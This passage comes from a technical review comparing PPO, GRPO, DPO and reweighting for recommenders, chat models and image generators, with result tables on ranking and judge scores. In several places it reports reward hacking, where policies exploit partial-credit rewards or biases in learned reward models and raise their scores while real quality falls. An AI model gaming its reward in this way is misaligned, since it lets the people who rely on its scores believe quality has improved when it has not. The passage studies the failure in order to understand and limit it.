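| hit@50 | 25.73 | 24.22 | 26.27 |
| hit@500 | 52.84 | 47.69 | 52.14 |

GRPO improved the top of the list but made the rest worse, which matters because many systems pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranking model. In the Netflix results above, PPO was similarly close to linear weights on NDCG@10 but 36% behind on hits in the top 50.

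The exact solution of the penalised objective could not cause this damage. Let p(i) be the chance that item i is the user's next choice. The average reward for suggesting item i is then p(i), so the exact solution multiplies each item's reference probability by exp(p(i)/β). If this moves item a above item b, then p(a) is larger than p(b). Every item that enters the top K is therefore more likely to be the user's next choice than any item that leaves it, so the expected hit rate can't fall.

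Chen and colleagues traced the drop in hit@500 to the negative advantages that GRPO gives to unmatched suggestions. Similar users often chose these suggestions, and because all users share one network, penalizing an item for one user also makes the model less likely to suggest it to others. When they removed the negative advantages, hit@500 no longer fell, but the gain at the top of the ranking disappeared too. When they kept only the negative advantages, hit@500 fell by 19 to 21 points. DPO caused similar damage when it rejected the imitation model's own top suggestions (a loss of 4.1 points of hit@500 on Office), but not when it rejected random items.

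The anchor in the last column is their proposed remedy. It samples 16 items outside the policy's current suggestions and penalises changes in those items' relative scores. It restored most of the lost hits on Office and all of them on the other four datasets, without significantly reducing NDCG@10.

The same mechanism may have contributed to DPO's collapse in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment. Their online DPO always prefers one of the policy's own suggestions over another, instead of preferring the user's choice. It could therefore lower the probability of plausible items with nothing to restore the probability of the logged ones, which would explain a loss of quality even where the learned score fell. Chen and colleagues found much smaller losses of quality, but they usually trained for one epoch, while Chidambaram and colleagues trained for 10 to 30.

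### When the reward is too sparse

Matching rewards can also have almost no effect. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, Li, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter recommender with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The share of users whose next post was in the top ten fell from 6.67% to 6.51%. In about 95% of cases, none of the sampled posts matched, so they all received the same reward and provided no learning signal. The final policy was less than 0.006 nats from the starting one. A second reward, which increased when the right post was ranked higher, produced the same results to four decimal places on most measures.

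How often the samples contain the right item is a better explanation than the short outputs, which Li and colleagues also blame because each post's identifier has only three codes. Chen and colleagues' recommenders generate three codes too, and GRPO still improved their top results. On Office and Industrial, about 40% of the samples at the start of training contained the right item, and NDCG@10 rose by 0.95 and 0.43 points. On Amazon Sports, only 11% did, and NDCG@10 rose by 0.01 points.

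A reward that gives partial credit would provide a signal more often. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding posts whose identifiers start with the same codes as the right one, since such posts have similar content. This is risky, because Tan and colleagues' reward also gave partial credit for similar items, and their policy learned to exploit it. A safer option might be to reward the policy for ranking the right item higher, even when it misses the top of the list. *R2QRec* (2026) trains a model to write search queries for recommendations. It reports that, in a study on books, about 88% of training steps had no reward gradient with a matching reward, compared with 6.4% with a reward based on the logarithm of the right item's rank.

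### A production ranker as the reward

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from JD.com's recommender team, in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, used a better learned reward than Chidambaram and colleagues did and got milder over-optimization. The reward came from a production ranking model that predicts clicks. Given one item that a user clicked and one that the user didn't, the model scores the clicked one higher about 76% of the time. The table shows the results after 2,500 steps.

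| | Right item in top 10 | Right item in top 50 | Predicted clicks, top 10 | Invalid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.198 | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.216 | 0.89% |
| GRPO plus imitation loss | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.239 | 0.59% |
| Selective GRPO plus imitation loss | 11.63% | 25.43% | – | 0.27% |

Plain GRPO raised the ranker's score by 9% while hits in the top ten fell by 6%. Adding the imitation loss prevented most of the decline and produced a higher learned score than GRPO alone. GRPO alone therefore seems to have damaged the policy's ability to generate sensible items, since a high learned score does not fully explain the decline. Xu and colleagues also report that more training data made the problem worse, with hits dropping sharply, so they used only one week of logs.

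AdaGRPO applies GRPO only when the policy ranks the user's actual choice outside its top third of candidates, while the ranker puts that choice near the top and random items near the bottom. Otherwise, the policy trains only on the imitation loss.

Selection effects weaken the evidence for these conditions. On average, the ranker moved the right item only from position 15.8 to 15.3 among 50 candidates. In cases where the policy did badly, the ranker moved the item from 30.1 to 18.7, but a random order would put it at about 25, so roughly five of the eleven places come from selecting those cases. When both conditions hold, the improvement rises to 23 places, partly because the second condition selects cases in which the ranker places the item high.

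One of the paper's tables also contradicts the results above. It splits the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty, and AdaGRPO's average lead over GRPO with a fixed imitation loss is only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.57 in the main results. The average across equal groups should match the overall figure, so either at least one of the tables is wrong or they use different data.

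Live tests give better evidence because they measure what users do with new recommendations. AdaGRPO increased page views by 0.43%, click-through by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23% over the production system, all statistically significant. GRPO with a fixed imitation loss produced no significant change in these measures. The two tests ran in different weeks against different production systems, so their results are not directly comparable.

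Language-model judges can also give credit for items that users never had the chance to choose. In *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026), a judge grades each product in the search results from 0 to 3, and reinforcement learning improved relevance on this kind of measure. A judge has its own biases, so this evidence is less direct than a live test.

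Learned scores can also help without any policy training. Chen and colleagues cite a live test at Kuaishou, where a recommender generated 512 candidates for each request. Showing the policy's own top choices changed the time people spent in the app by 0.01%, while selecting from the candidates with a reward model raised it by 0.54%. The reward model could select only items the policy had proposed, which limits the harm from its errors.

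### Language models

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the original DPO paper suggested PPO did worse than DPO for language models. In 2024, controlled comparisons by Shusheng Xu and colleagues and by Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did better. But a comparison of PPO with offline DPO changes both the loss and the source of the training responses, so it can't show which of them matters.

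In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of training on fresh replies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on replies that the policy wrote once before training, every few steps, or at every step, and with GRPO on fresh replies. A reward model of the same size scored the replies in every chat run, and a program checked the answers in mathematics.

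| | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new replies every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

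Offline DPO was the weakest method on every test. Online DPO and GRPO scored close to each other in mathematics, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, which of them did better depended on the judge. Training on fresh replies therefore mattered more than the choice of loss. Generating new replies only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on MATH-500.

Online DPO with a reward model did worst of the variants in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment. It worked for Lanchantin and colleagues, probably because their reward model scored new replies much more accurately than Chidambaram and colleagues' model scored unrated items. Lanchantin and colleagues also used their reward model's length-adjusted score to choose which version of each chat policy to keep. This rule would probably have picked bad policies if over-optimization had been severe. However, the judges are also language models,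 so they may share some of the reward model's biases.

Online training doesn't always do better than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages, compared offline and online DPO with the same external reward model. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 over its baseline within 200 steps and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's biases. That is plausible, but the lack of improvement alone doesn't show that the learned score was rising.

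### Why online training can win with the same data

A reward model can help even though it learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO and so can't contain any additional information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent the same set of rewards as the policies' log-ratios and both stages of training find the exact optimum. The optimal policy for the best reward model r then has r as its implicit reward, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons. This policy therefore fits the data as well as r does, and no other policy can fit it better, so it is also an optimum of DPO.

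In practice, the results differ. The paper trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward models started from the same checkpoints as the policies and were trained on the same human comparisons. In the online runs, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a pair for DPO. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

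| Win rate | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the initial policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Online training then searches only among policies optimal for a simple reward. As evidence, the paper reports that a small reward model chose among a large policy's summaries about as well as a large reward model did.

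If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The paper tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

Neither test is conclusive. GPT-4o wrote, ranked and judged the two-word summaries, so that experiment changed the source of the preferences as well as the length. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so its labels were probably poor. Online training would then bring no benefit, whether or not judging summaries is easier than writing them.

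The paper argues that if a policy makes only one choice, learning the reward is as hard as learning the policy, because each can be computed directly from the other. Recommending a single item is such a problem, so a reward model would have no advantage in simplicity to make up for its errors on unrated items. This is consistent with the failure of PPO and online DPO in Chidambaram and colleagues' study, though the argument implies only that they bring no benefit, not that they cause such large losses.

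Reweighting and online reinforcement learning are also closer than they seem. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a version of REINFORCE that draws new outputs only every S steps. Let ρ be the policy that wrote the current outputs, and suppose rewards are positive. Each step reduces

−sum of ρ(y) · r(y) · log π(y).

Right after new outputs are sampled, the policy π equals the sampling distribution ρ, and the step is an ordinary REINFORCE update. If ρ then stays fixed for many steps, π approaches ρ(y) · r(y) / Z, the solution of linear reweighting. Offline reweighting is the extreme case, where the outputs come from a log and never change. Choosing between REINFORCE and offline reweighting therefore partly means choosing how often to refresh the outputs, and fresh outputs need a reward that covers them.

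### Image generators

Image generators can also learn by reweighting or by policy gradients. Many turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) describes a reweighting method in which the model generates images, a reward function gives each one a score r, and the model trains on them with weights proportional to exp(r/λ). Repeated rounds compound, as in recommendation, so ten rounds at λ = 1 have the same target as one round at λ = 0.1. With a learned reward, the method has the same feedback loop as PPO. It also gives every step in generating an image the same weight, which makes it hard to learn which steps mattered.

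Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as a separate decision. "Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" (2023) reported that one such method, DDPO, raised rewards more effectively than reweighting did. DPOK, from the same year, combined policy gradients with a KL penalty. But a higher reward doesn't guarantee better images, and later work with GRPO has found clear cases of over-optimization.

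*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a learned model of people's preferences between images. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became badly over-saturated. The paper attributes this to GRPO's scaling, which turned tiny and possibly meaningless differences between HPSv2's scores into large advantages. With a second reward model, whose scores varied more, the images took longer to deteriorate. The paper's own method, which compares images in pairs instead, produced images that did not deteriorate during long training.

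The failures depend on the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows images from step 780 of another GRPO run, with people appearing for no reason and realistic scenes drifting toward animation. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human judges compared models trained with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with the model they started from. Training on PickScore, a learned preference score, lowered image quality, while training on a reward for legible text lowered both quality and visual appeal. The legible-text reward comes from text recognition instead of learned preferences, so this result shows that a reward can do harm just by leaving out most of what people care about.

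The usual remedies help only partly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that a KL penalty and tighter clipping delay the failures. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking but also limits the improvement, much as in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping avoids the collapse but doesn't remove its cause. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a more selective method, GARDO, which adapts the strength of the penalty during training and encourages varied images.

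### The results side by side

The table below summarizes the main results. "Coverage" is the set of outputs for which each method needs a reward, and "noise" is the most likely source of error in that reward.

| Method | Reward source | Coverage | Noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, recommender (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Model trained on ratings | Policy's suggestions, mostly unrated | Fixed errors | NDCG@10 down 34% to 77% on public data |
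| Online DPO, same recommender | Same model, choosing between pairs | Policy's suggestions, mostly unrated | Fixed errors | NDCG@10 down 89% to 98% on public data |
| Exponential reweighting, same recommender | Users' ratings | Logged items only | Rating noise, selective ratings | NDCG@10 up 9% to 12% on public data |
| GRPO, recommender (Chen and colleagues) | Match with logged choice | Policy's suggestions | Good alternatives count as wrong | Better top results on most datasets, fewer hits in the top 500 |
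| GRPO, forum posts (Li and colleagues) | Match with logged choice | Policy's suggestions | Hardly any matches | Almost no change |
| GRPO, shopping (Xu and colleagues) | Production click model | Policy's suggestions | Fixed errors on rarely shown items | Top-10 hits down 6%, or up 6% with selective use |
| Offline DPO, chat (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Language reward model | Initial policy's replies | Fixed errors | AlpacaEval from 27% to 53% |
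| Online DPO, chat (same study) | Same reward model | Current policy's replies | Fixed errors | AlpacaEval from 27% to 83% |
| GRPO, images (*Pref-GRPO*) | Learned preference score | Policy's images | Fixed errors, enlarged by scaling | Score rises, quality collapses near step 160 |
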